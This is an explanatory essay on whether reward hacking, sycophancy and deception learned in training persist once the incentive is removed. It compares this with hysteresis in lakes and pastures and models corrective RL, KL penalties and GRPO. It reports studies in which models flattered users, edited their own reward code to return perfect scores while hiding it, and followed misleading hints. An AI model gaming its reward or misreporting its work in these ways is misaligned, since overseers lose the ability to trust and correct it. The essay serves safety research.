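# Does learned misbehaviour in AI models reverse when its incentive is removed, and what does it take to train it out?

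## What hysteresis would mean for a trained model

A system shows hysteresis when its present state depends on its past. Two pieces of iron in the same magnetic field can be magnetised differently if the field rose to its present strength for one and fell to it for the other. In *What is Hysteresis?*, Morris traces the word to the physicist James Alfred Ewing, who noticed in the 1880s that a stretched wire's thermoelectric properties at a given load depended on whether the load was rising or falling.

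Researchers now apply the term "hysteresis" to AI language models. Training sometimes rewards a model for cheating, flattering or deceiving, and the model learns to do it. Developers who discover this want to restore the earlier behaviour. Removing the reward would be enough if the model had no hysteresis, but otherwise they would have to do more.

### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was".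 Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, named George W. Bush and then went on to executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave his name and dates in office, then stopped.

Most of this further training uses one of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example answers and train it to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a program that checks a sum, or from a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. GRPO, a common form of RL, compares each answer's score with those of a group of answers to the same prompt. The third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability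 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, and that some of the lost probability may go to answers that don't appear in the data.

RL on language models usually includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a fixed reference model. The training then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference, and KL measures how far their answer probabilities have come apart. A large β keeps the model close to the reference; a small one leaves it freer to chase reward. The reference is normally the model as it stood when that stage of training began. For a repair this matters a good deal. A reference from before the misbehaviour pulls the model towards its old conduct, and a reference from afterwards pulls it towards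 the misbehaviour.

During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Ai2, a research institute, built Tülu 3 by fine-tuning on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and then running RL on about 10,000 prompts. Each stage started from the previous stage's checkpoint, so a bad habit from one stage enters the next. Rollback means returning to a checkpoint from before the habit, which also discards any useful training that came later. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small add-on to them. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of up to 10,000. As long as the add-on stays separate, deleting it restores the earlier model exactly.

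### Misbehaviour that pays

The incentive for a behaviour is whatever in the reward or the training data reinforces it. Incentives can favour misbehaviour because the score is only a proxy for what developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference as Δ = r* − r̃, where r* is the true objective and r̃ is the score in use. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards answers with higher r̃ but lower r*.

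Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) retells an old example from a boat-racing game. The player earned points at checkpoints along the course, and the trained system circled the checkpoints endlessly without finishing the race. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL training, describes a case involving a language model. The reward was the sum of points for correct answers and separate points for various behaviours, and by step 1302 the total was still climbing while accuracy fell. Changing the relative weights would only have moved the hack elsewhere. The fix was to give the behaviour points only when the answer was correct.

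Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate, is a related kind of misbehaviour. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model rated a user's poem highly after writing in its private notes that the poem was bad. Anthropic also gives an example of deception, in which a model edited its own reward code to always return a perfect 100 and did not tell the user. The model had first gone through a series of easier cheats, beginning with political flattery. It tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the tampering in seven. A model trained only to be helpful never tried to do so in 100,000 trials.

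Anthropic then trained the flattery away. This greatly reduced the tampering that had grown out of it, but did not eliminate it. The setting was artificial (the researchers told the model that it was in training and gave it a private scratchpad), and the model rarely tampered even before the flattery was removed.

### What it means to take the incentive away

Only further training changes a model's weights, so they do not drift back by themselves. Morris discusses a similar device, the simple integrator, whose output is the running total of its input. When the input drops to zero, the total stays the same. Morris does not count this as hysteresis, although the device has a memory.

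"Removing the incentive" can therefore mean any of three things, and they test different claims.

Developers can stop the training that rewarded the behaviour. The behaviour then stays by definition, and its staying says nothing about hysteresis.

Training can continue with a corrected reward, like the one that gave credit for good behaviour only when the answer was also correct. Whether the hack then declines depends on whether the model's attempts include honest answers that score higher than the hacks. A reward that scores hacks and honest answers equally favours neither.

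Another option is to train against the behaviour, with data or rewards chosen to remove it. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, using a model organism, which is a model deliberately taught to misbehave. It picked a wrong multiple-choice answer whenever a hint in the prompt pointed to that answer. In one run, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 hinted questions, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. In another, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the hinted one.

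Corrective training includes both continuing to train with a corrected reward and training against the behaviour. Training against the behaviour adds a new incentive in the opposite direction. If it works, it shows that an opposing incentive can reverse the behaviour, but not that the behaviour would have reversed once the original incentive was removed. Much of the disagreement over hysteresis in models comes from conflating the two.

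### Four results that go by the name of hysteresis

In the strict case, called bistability, a system has two stable states under the same conditions. Morris's simplest example is a relay that switches on when its input rises above one threshold and switches off only when the input falls below a lower one. Between the thresholds, the relay can be on or off, depending on which threshold the input crossed last. Ecologists describe certain lakes in the same way.

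Morris also describes a genetic switch made of two genes that repress each other. Adding a chemical, IPTG, has little effect until its concentration reaches about 40 micromolar, when the level of one protein jumps. Removing the IPTG does not bring the protein back down, because the lower threshold is at a negative concentration, which is impossible. Heat turns the switch off instead. A language model that behaved like this would keep hacking after its incentive was gone, and its developers would need another way to stop it. To demonstrate hysteresis, an experimenter would have to raise and lower the incentive in stages, for example by changing the share of tasks on which a hack is rewarded, let training settle at each stage, and find two different thresholds.

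Path dependence is a much weaker condition than hysteresis. It requires only that the route of training make some difference to the final model, whether or not two stable states exist. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports that when two models train on the same amounts of the same two data sources but in opposite orders, their weights differ by a component whose sign flips when the order is reversed.

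Ordinary tests can miss differences left by earlier training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion weights and continued pretraining one on safety material and another on web text. The added text was about 1% of the amount already used to train the model. After identical SFT, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability. Identical DPO then cut the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The effect shrank almost to nothing when the added text was a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training, so it may be small in models with very long training histories.

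*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) uses "hysteresis" as what it calls an operational label. Models that reached the same final β in DPO by different routes ended with different capabilities, and training at high β caused damage that remained after β was lowered. These results show history dependence, but establishing bistability would require a demonstration of two stable states, or at least much longer training at the final β.

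A slow but complete return is easy to mistake for either. Morris does not count simple delays as hysteresis, nor systems whose input–output loop closes into a single line when the input changes slowly enough. For a trained model, changing the input more slowly corresponds to training for more steps. If an experimenter stops after applying as many corrective steps as there were steps that trained the hacking, and some hacking remains, they can't tell whether it is permanent.

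Some models return fully to their original visible behaviour but relearn the lost behaviour faster than a fresh model would learn it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on models trained one way and then back until their behaviour score matched its original value. These models still assigned higher probability to the data from the first phase than the untouched base model did, and the difference was larger when that phase had lasted longer. By the broad definition, they show hysteresis in their response to further training but not in their visible behaviour.

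### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a behaviour from showing, and removal also stops it from returning easily. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case of suppression without removal. The experimenters edited a small model's weights so that it no longer produced a memorised secret, then trained it on the secret again. The secret came back in one to three training steps, depending on which weights they had edited, while the unedited model needed two to reach the same level of confidence. The secret did stay hidden through fifty steps of training that did not include it, so suppression can withstand unrelated training and still give no protection against deliberate retraining.

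The best account of why this happens is from Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They pretrained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. Early in fine-tuning, the models' use of the dropped rules fell from one half to almost nothing. But for orders of magnitude more steps, the models could still interpret those rules in a prompt, and their internal representations of the rules hardly changed.

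Suppression and decay have different causes. A steady push in one direction suppresses the behaviour in a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step). The representations decay only because random noise in the updates accumulates, which takes a time proportional to 1/η². Tripling the learning rate makes suppression three times as fast and decay nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues also found that a penalty pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could delay or prevent the decay.

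They saw the same order of events in a model that had learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100. If French text returned to the training data before about step 100, the model recovered French at once. After that, relearning was markedly harder.

These were small models trained with SFT, and they lost knowledge from pretraining, which is probably more deeply ingrained than a trick learned in a few hundred steps of RL. The timings will not carry over, but the order of events may well. If it does, a developer who ends corrective training as soon as the tests look clean will tend to stop after the misbehaviour has been suppressed but before it has been removed.

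### Measuring a reversal

Four measures distinguish these possibilities. In a hypothetical example, a coding model tampers with its tests on 2% of tasks. Training with a faulty reward raises the rate to 60% in 200 steps. The developers then correct the reward. After 200 corrective steps the rate is 15%, and it reaches 2% at step 700. All figures in this example, including those in the table, are made up.

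| Measure | Calculation | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Residual rate | Rate after corrective training minus rate before the behaviour was learned | 15% − 2% = 13 points at step 200; zero at step 700 |
| Cost ratio | Steps needed to get back to the starting rate, divided by steps that taught the behaviour | 700 ÷ 200 = 3.5 |
| Relearning speed | Steps to teach a model that never had the behaviour, divided by steps to bring it back in the repaired one | 200 ÷ 40 = 5 times as fast |
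| Prompt gap | Rate on prompts resembling the bad training minus rate on ordinary prompts | 22% − 2% = 20 points |

A residual rate means little without the number of corrective steps. At step 200, the invented model's results could fit any kind of lasting change, but by step 700 they show that its ordinary behaviour was returning slowly. If the rate had levelled off at 8%, there would be no ratio of training steps to report, and the finding would be the remaining 6-point gap. The ratio also requires matched training settings, because halving the learning rate can double the number of steps without making the behaviour any harder to remove.

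Whether relearning counts as fast depends on the comparison model. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models that switched languages, models that had once learned German relearned it faster than models with no earlier German training learned it. Some of the comparison models had first been trained on English. That control matters because an earlier language of any kind might have sped up later learning. For the invented coder, the equivalent is a model given the same amount of RL, including the corrective part, but without the faulty reward.

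The prompt gap detects misbehaviour that now persists mainly on prompts like those it was learned on. This is a particular worry with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from training on narrow bad examples. The gap also needs a baseline. If the invented coder had always tampered one point more often on such prompts, training accounts for 19 of the 20 points. Given a gap that size and relearning that is five times as fast, its developers have suppressed the tampering but not removed it. Whether the model is bistable remains open, because nobody has raised and lowered the incentive in stages.

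Before He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, one of their models, to follow misleading hints, it already did so on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer correctly. Training raised the rate to 70.3%, and SFT on honest answers lowered it to 5.9%. The residual rate, relative to the starting point, is about minus 20 points. Anyone who assumed a starting rate of zero would have reported about 6 points of lasting damage, when the correction had lowered the rate below its starting level.

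The overshoot did not prevent the cheating from returning. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the cheating rate from 5.9% to 11.1%, while training on 2,000 new examples of cheating raised it from 5.9% to 35.5%. That second increase was about 30 points, whereas the original training, also on 2,000 examples, had raised the rate by 44. If both runs made the same number of passes over their data, this model relearned cheating more slowly than it first learned it.

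## Ecological models of hysteresis and how well field evidence supports them

Shallow lakes are the standard example of bistability. In their natural condition, they usually have clear water and plenty of underwater plants. As farms and towns add nutrients such as phosphorus, the water may stay clear for years, then quickly turn murky with algae, and most of the plants disappear. Cutting nutrients back to their level just before the collapse often fails to bring the plants back. Ecologists have modelled such collapses mathematically since the 1970s, but they still disagree about how many real ecosystems behave this way.

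### Sheep on a pasture

Noy-Meir (1975), in *Stability of Grazing Systems*, set the growth of a pasture against what its animals eat:

dV/dt = G(V) − c(V)·H

V is the amount of green vegetation, G(V) is how fast it grows, c(V) is how fast each animal eats, and H is the number of animals per unit area. Sparse grass has few leaves to grow with and dense grass shades itself, so growth is fastest at intermediate density. Each animal eats faster as the grass thickens, up to a maximum rate.

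Suppose the grass also has a reserve that the sheep can't reach, such as roots. The curves for growth and grazing can then cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable states, one lush and one nearly bare, with the same number of sheep on each. The middle crossing is a threshold. Just above it the grass grows faster than the sheep eat it, and just below it the sheep eat the grass faster than it grows.

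Noy-Meir compares the pasture to a ball in a container with two hollows. A farmer with a bare pasture can take the sheep off until the grass passes the turning point, then put the same number back. On a lush pasture, alternating rest with heavy grazing can only do harm, because a spell of heavy grazing may push the grass below the turning point. The farmer gets little warning from the sheep, which can go on eating well until the crash.

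Only some pastures would behave this way. Noy-Meir combined three measured curves of sheep grazing with six of pasture growth. In five of the 18 combinations, the pasture could crash. In the other 13, one of which is doubtful, it would thin out gradually.

The most direct evidence came from an earlier grazing trial by Morley, with five, six or seven ewes per acre. Under continuous grazing at six or seven ewes per acre, sheep did well on some plots and badly on others treated identically, with little in between. Averaging the weights would have hidden this split. But Morley had only three plots for each treatment, which is very few for establishing two distinct groups.

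### The lake equation

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, give a model that fits in one line:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·x^p/(x^p + h^p)

For a lake, x is the amount of nutrients held in floating algae, which make the water murky. The other terms are:

- a, the rate at which nutrients enter the lake
- bx, the rate at which they leave, which rises in proportion to x
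- r·x^p/(x^p + h^p), the rate at which the lake recycles its own nutrients back into the algae

Recycling is close to zero when x is well below h, reaches half of r when x equals h, and levels off near r as x rises further. The exponent p sets how abruptly recycling increases.

Take b = r = h = 1 and p = 8, in arbitrary units. The lake is at rest when dx/dt is zero, which means

a = x − x^8/(x^8 + 1)

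As x increases, the right-hand side rises, falls and rises again. It changes direction where its slope is zero, which happens when 8x^7 = (1 + x^8)^2. The two positive solutions, x ≈ 0.77 and x ≈ 1.20, give a ≈ 0.66 and a ≈ 0.39.

As nutrient input a rises slowly from zero, the water becomes a little murkier, with x climbing to 0.77. When a passes 0.66, the clear state disappears and x rises to about 1.64. Returning a to 0.65 barely changes anything. The lake stays murky until a falls below 0.39, when x drops from 1.20 to about 0.39. To recover the clear water, the lake's managers have to cut nutrient input to about 41% below the level at which the clear state disappeared.

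### Why the two thresholds differ

The gap between the thresholds comes from the recycling term, a positive feedback in which more algae cause more recycling, which feeds more algae. In real lakes, much of the feedback runs through plants and fish. Plants hold down the sediment and shelter *Daphnia*, small animals that eat algae. Once the plants are gone, fish eat the *Daphnia* and stir up the mud while looking for food, and the murky water keeps new plants from growing.

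Feedback can give the lake two stable states only if, at some value of x, a little more algae increases recycling by more than it increases losses. This means the steepest slope of the recycling term must exceed b. With h = 1 and p = 8, that slope is about 2.03r, so r must be above roughly 0.49 when b = 1. The table shows what happens on either side of that value.

| Recycling strength r | Input a at which the clear state is lost | Input a at which it returns |
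|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No jump | No jump |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | Never (−0.04) |

At r = 0.4, the lake's murkiness follows the same curve whether inflow rises or falls. At r = 0.6, the lake has hysteresis, but probably too little for a field ecologist to notice. At r = 1.5, the return threshold is negative, so the lake would stay murky even if the inflow stopped completely, much as the genetic switch stayed on after IPTG was removed. Whether a language model's training has any comparable feedback depends on its learning rule.

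### Two ways back

To clear a murky lake, managers can lower the nutrient input past the second threshold, or they can leave the input alone and change the lake's state directly, for example by removing most of its fish. Scheffer and colleagues call the second approach "shock therapy".

According to the equation, a shock should work if it pushes x below the boundary between the lake's two stable states. With r back at 1 and a at 0.5, the clear state is at x ≈ 0.50, the turbid state is at x ≈ 1.45, and the boundary is at x = 1. If removing fish lowers x from 1.45 to 0.9, the lake keeps clearing on its own until x settles at 0.50. If x falls only to 1.1, it climbs back to 1.45. At a = 0.6, the shock has to bring x below about 0.90. When a is above 0.66, the lake has no stable clear state, so any shock helps only temporarily.

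Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, is a well-known case of recovery through lower nutrients. It lost its stoneworts, a group of underwater plants, in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. The plants did not recover until the 1990s, after phosphorus had gradually fallen well below the level at which they had vanished, which matches the loop the equation predicts.

A long delay could produce the same loop. In some lakes with long records, fish and underwater plants have taken 10 to 15 years to respond to a change in nutrients, partly because old seeds lie buried and the sediment becomes harder to root in. Veluwe's decline and recovery were about two decades apart. A single decline and recovery can't show whether the plants would have returned at the higher phosphorus level if the lake had stayed there longer.

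Shocks can also make a lake worse. Farming around Lake Apopka in Florida had gradually made it more vulnerable before a hurricane destroyed its plants in 1947. Scheffer and colleagues think the storm probably triggered the collapse in water quality. If so, calmer weather would only have postponed the collapse, because the lake had already lost much of its ability to recover from a shock.

As evidence that a shock can restore clear water, Scheffer and colleagues cite the five-year results of four fish-removal projects in small Dutch and Danish lakes. They say such treatment can clear a lake permanently if nutrient levels are not too high. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) disagree, citing longer monitoring records in which lakes gradually turned murky again over 5 to 10 years unless nutrients had also fallen. Five years is therefore too short to show whether a lake will stay clear. Daniel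 Graeber, one of Davidson's co-authors, concludes in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory fish cannot keep a lake clear in the long run and that the only remedy is a sustained cut in nutrients.

### Experiments that looked for two stable states

Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, searched the literature for experiments that manipulated a population, community or whole ecosystem in a way that could reveal bistability. They found 35 and sorted them by result.

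| Setting | Showed alternative stable states | Showed none | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Most of the 14 inconclusive experiments ended too soon. Six of the 13 positive experiments had minor flaws. Schröder and colleagues excused these flaws because other studies of the same systems supported the results and the experiments had usually run for a long time.

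The difference between laboratory and field results is hard to interpret. Laboratory researchers mostly used plankton, insects and single-celled organisms, which reproduce quickly enough for an experiment to cover many generations. They also kept conditions constant, without storms or new arrivals. These conditions may allow two stable states that would never last outdoors, or they may make states that do exist outdoors easier to see. The field cases that did show bistability include arctic salt marshes after heavy grazing by geese, so two stable states are possible in nature.

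The evidence from lakes was weak. Only two of the experiments were on whole ecosystems, both shallow lakes. One showed no alternative stable state, and the other was inconclusive. In a separate pond-scale experiment, predators and prey settled into different states depending on their starting numbers, but only when the ponds were moderately productive.

### Looking for thresholds in pooled data

In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) looked for thresholds in 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. The effects came from 36 meta-analyses, each of which combines many separate studies. If ecosystems have thresholds, responses should become more varied once the pressure is strong enough to tip some systems but not others. If they also have alternative states, the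 responses might fall into two clusters.

In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the responses changed with the strength of the pressure. The spread of the responses changed in eight, and the pattern fit a threshold in only three of those eight. In none of the meta-analyses did the responses form two clusters.

Hillebrand and colleagues also ran their tests on simulated data with known thresholds. The tests worked well on clean data, but moderate noise made the test for clusters useless, so its failure to find clusters in real data is weak evidence that there are none. The real data also could not have shown hysteresis directly, because each effect is the difference between a disturbed system and an undisturbed one, and nobody removed the disturbance.

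Lade, Wang-Erlandsson and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical pressure-response relations can benefit assessment of safe operating spaces*, replied that pooling hides thresholds that lie at different levels in different ecosystems. They also argued that managers who ignore partial evidence of a threshold may do permanent damage while expecting the ecosystem to recover. Both points are fair, and Hillebrand's simulations support the first. But Lade and colleagues are defending thresholds in general, and much of their evidence concerns abrupt change rather than hysteresis. One database they cite, Walker and Meyers (2004), deliberately includes systems with only one stable state so that researchers can learn to distinguish them from systems with more than one.

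### Nine hundred shallow lakes

Davidson and colleagues tested the theory on shallow lakes, the ecosystem where it had seemed best supported. They compared nutrient levels with chlorophyll, a measure of algae, using 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and North America. In data from single summers, the points are loosely scattered. That scatter could come from two kinds of lake, or from one kind that varies a lot from year to year.

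To test for two stable states, the researchers averaged each lake's data over as many as five years. In simulations, averaging separated the data points into two groups when lakes had two stable states, and drew them towards a single line when lakes had one. The data from real lakes moved towards a single line, with no second group, and nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in five-year average chlorophyll.

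This is stronger evidence than the pooled meta-analyses provide, because the lakes are alike and the method could detect two states when the simulations contained them. However, only 99 lakes had enough data for a five-year average, and only 27 did when Davidson and colleagues restricted the data to the middle range of nutrients, where two states would be most likely. Their main simulation also put the states far apart, with chlorophyll levels of 40 and 170 at 1 milligram of nitrogen per litre, so the result is weaker evidence about lakes with a smaller difference.

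In a conference abstract, Davidson and Sayer report that sediments from three shallow lakes show decades of gradual biological change before the loss of underwater plants, with no clear sign of a sudden shift. Some gradual change is compatible with the lake equation, in which x doubles from 0.39 to 0.77 along the clear branch before the collapse, but the missing jump is harder to explain. One possible reason is that lakes vary in depth. As the water grows murkier, plants die in the deepest parts first, so many small collapses can look like smooth change across the whole lake, and the lake's overall hysteresis may be weak or absent.

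The disagreement is therefore partly about how often the feedback is strong enough. Scheffer and colleagues had already said that deeper lakes might respond smoothly, and neither side disputes that plants help keep water clear. Davidson and colleagues deny that this effect can hold a lake in a different state for long at the same nutrient level. On present evidence, ecologists should not assume that a murky lake is bistable.

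### The ecologist's standard of proof

*Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) treats field observations as only hints of alternative stable states. A sudden collapse can also happen in a system with one stable state if its response is steep enough, or it may be part of a cycle. Scheffer and colleagues had included abrupt changes in the North Pacific around 1977 and 1989 among their examples, but Schröder and colleagues cite a longer record in which these changes look like a regular oscillation lasting decades.

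The most complete test of hysteresis takes one system forward through one threshold and back through the other. The driver has to go past each threshold, because the system may hardly change at the threshold itself. Testing separate systems at different fixed levels doesn't show how any one system responds when the driver is reversed. Schröder and colleagues found only one conclusive experiment of this kind, which used baker's yeast.

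The system needs enough time to settle at every step. Schröder and colleagues require a new state to last until every individual present at the start has died and been replaced, which takes at least the lifespan of the longest-lived species. In some experiments, researchers removed a predator, and its prey grew too large for it to eat and survived when it came back. The old community would return once these large prey died, because no new prey could reach that size with the predator present. Until then, the community looked as if it had switched to a new state. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, add that the new state must persist without continued manipulation, so a lake that stays clear only while managers keep removing fish does not qualify.

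In a third kind of test, researchers start similar systems in different states under identical conditions and watch whether they converge. This can be quicker than following a full loop, but the conditions have to fall between the two thresholds. With the equation's original settings and a = 0.5, a lake that starts at x = 0.9 ends up at 0.50, while one that starts at x = 1.1 ends up at 1.45. At either a = 0.3 or a = 0.7, the two lakes converge, so an experimenter who tried only those levels would wrongly conclude that there is no hysteresis.

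An experimenter could run the same test on a language model by taking one checkpoint from before it learned to cheat and another from after, training both with the same reward, and seeing whether their cheating rates converge. Models have no lifespan to set the length of the experiment, so training would have to continue until both rates levelled off. The experimenter would also need to try several strengths of incentive.

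## How a learning rule can fail to undo a behaviour it taught

The lake equation allows two stable states because algae drive the recycling that feeds more algae. A very small model is enough to see whether training contains a similar feedback. It has one prompt and two possible answers, an honest one and a hack, and it gives the hack with probability p. The log-odds of hacking are

θ = ln(p / (1 − p))

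so θ is 0 when p is 0.5, and about 6.9 when p is 0.999. A language model computes scores and converts them into probabilities, and training changes the scores. Here θ stands for the score.

### Reversing the reward

Policy gradient, the basic method of RL, moves the scores in the direction that raises average reward fastest. Let Δr be the hack's reward minus the honest answer's. Average reward rises by Δr for each unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) for each unit of θ. In its exact form, which averages over every possible answer instead of a sample, the rule is

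dθ/dt = Δr · p(1 − p)

with time t in units that set the learning rate to 1.

When Δr is zero, θ stays at whatever value it has, and when Δr changes sign, θ moves back through the same values. So the system has memory but no hysteresis, like Morris's integrator. With Δr = 1, the hacking rate takes 58 units of training to rise from 2% to 60%, and with Δr = −1 it takes 58 units to fall back. If the corrected reward favours the honest answer by only 0.1, the fall takes 584 units. A developer could therefore find that removing the behaviour takes ten times as much training as teaching it, even in a system with no hysteresis.

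GRPO also divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which changes the speed of learning but not its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction depends on J, the chance that the grader rewards a right answer minus the chance that it rewards a wrong one. Wrong answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. At J = 0 they have no tendency either way.

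In one experiment, a 3-billion-weight model was trained on Python problems using graders with deliberately chosen error rates. Its accuracy started at about 12.8%. Accuracy rose to 20.8% with a perfect grader and ended at 13.4% with one that rewarded right and wrong answers equally often. With a grader that rewarded 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, it fell to 0.16%. Each run kept the same grader throughout, so the experiment does not show how a model behaves when its incentive reverses during training.

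A positive J may also work too slowly to matter. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with real test suites that passed some wrong programs but still favoured correct ones overall. The share of wrongly rewarded answers fell slowly in one model family and stayed flat in two others, even when training ran twice as long. Part of the reason may be that tests that favour correct programs on average can still miss a particular bug every time. Δr for that bug is then zero, so the reward never discourages it.

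### The pull of the reference model

A KL penalty of strength β adds a second force. With two answers, the penalty's slope with respect to p is θ − θ_ref, where θ_ref is the reference model's log-odds of hacking. The rule becomes

dθ/dt = p(1 − p) · [Δr − β(θ − θ_ref)]

and the bracket is zero at a single point:

θ* = θ_ref + Δr/β

θ rises when it is below θ*, because the bracket is positive there, and falls when it is above θ*, so the model ends at θ* from any starting point. If an experimenter raises Δr in stages and lowers it again, letting the model settle each time, θ* follows the same straight line in both directions.

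The result extends to any number of answers. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL distance to that policy. A real network may be unable to represent the policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in that case, training with a small β tends to settle on a few outputs and lose the rest of the reference model's variety.

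If the reference model hacks 2% of the time, Δr is 1 and β is 0.2, the incentive adds 5 to θ and the hacking rate settles at 75%. Once Δr falls to zero, the rate returns to 2%, even without any reward for honesty.

Now suppose the developers start a new stage of training with the corrupted checkpoint as the reference. With Δr at zero, the resting point is 75%. To get back to 2%, they need Δr = −1, an opposing incentive as strong as the original. If they later remove that opposing incentive but keep the same reference, the rate returns to 75%. The learning rule is the same in both cases, and whether the behaviour reverses depends only on the choice of reference.

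Developers commonly choose training setups that lack a pull towards the earlier model. In the training described in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), each DPO stage uses its own starting checkpoint as the reference. The GRPO stages have no KL penalty because the researchers did not consider the original pretrained model a suitable reference for a model that had already gone through SFT or DPO.

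The form of the penalty also affects how much honest behaviour remains for later training to reinforce. If the reference model hacks half the time, with Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, the usual penalty leaves honest answers with about 0.005% of the probability. A "forward" KL penalty, which penalises the model for dropping behaviours the reference shows, leaves them with about 4.8%. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this penalty also fails if β is small enough compared with the reward gap, but the honest share then shrinks in proportion to β rather than exponentially.

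### When honest answers become rare

In practice, RL learns only from the answers a model samples, whereas an exact policy gradient accounts for every possible answer, however unlikely. If honest answers have probability 0.001, the chance that a GRPO group of eight contains at least one is 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 1 in 125. In the other groups, every answer is a hack and gets the same score, so every score equals the group's average and the reward gives no gradient. *ExTra* (2026) notes that in such a group only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts.

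*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) gives the general formula for how often every answer in a group gets the same reward. If a share q of answers earns the reward, this happens with probability (1 − q)^g + q^g in a group of size g. In groups of eight, it happens more than half the time once q falls below 0.083. That threshold drops to 0.042 for groups of 16 and 0.021 for groups of 32, so doubling the group size only roughly halves it.

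Uniform groups are common in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 58.8% of 16,882 steps in a GRPO run on mathematics problems, and the share rose as training went on. Many are harmless, since a group of eight right answers is also uniform. But *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable whether or not the groups are harmless.

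The rare mixed group does give a strong training signal. One honest answer alongside seven hacks scores about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's mean, and each hack scores 0.4 below. GRPO therefore still moves the model toward honesty on average, but the outcome depends on how many mixed groups a run contains. With 64 prompts per step, a run of 200 steps draws 12,800 groups. If the model answers honestly with probability 0.001, about 100 of them are mixed. If that probability is one in a million, nine runs out of ten would contain no mixed groups, and training would leave those models unchanged.

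SFT avoids the wait because its honest answers come from outside the model. It raises the logarithm of the honest answer's probability, which gives

dθ/dt = −p

Near p = 1 this is close to full speed, where policy gradient's p(1 − p) is almost zero. GRPO lies in between. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that policy gradient climbs the probability q of a rewarded answer, GRPO approximately arcsin√q, and fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers approximately ln q. Putting the two-answer model into each rule gives the time needed to bring hacking down to 50%, with Δr = −1 and no KL penalty:

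| Starting hacking rate | SFT on honest answers | GRPO, very large groups | Exact policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 99% | 5.6 | 20 | 108 |
| 99.9% | 7.9 | 63 | 1,013 |
| 99.99% | 10.2 | 200 | 10,017 |

The SFT time grows with the logarithm of the odds of hacking, while the policy-gradient time grows with the odds themselves. At odds of 1,000 to 1, the logarithm is about 7, and the last stretch adds one more unit to the SFT time. These units belong to an idealised rule and don't predict the number of training steps, and real optimisers rescale their updates. Training on the model's own correct answers would be as fast per step as SFT, but a model that hacks 99.9% of the time has to write about 1,000 answers to produce a correct one.

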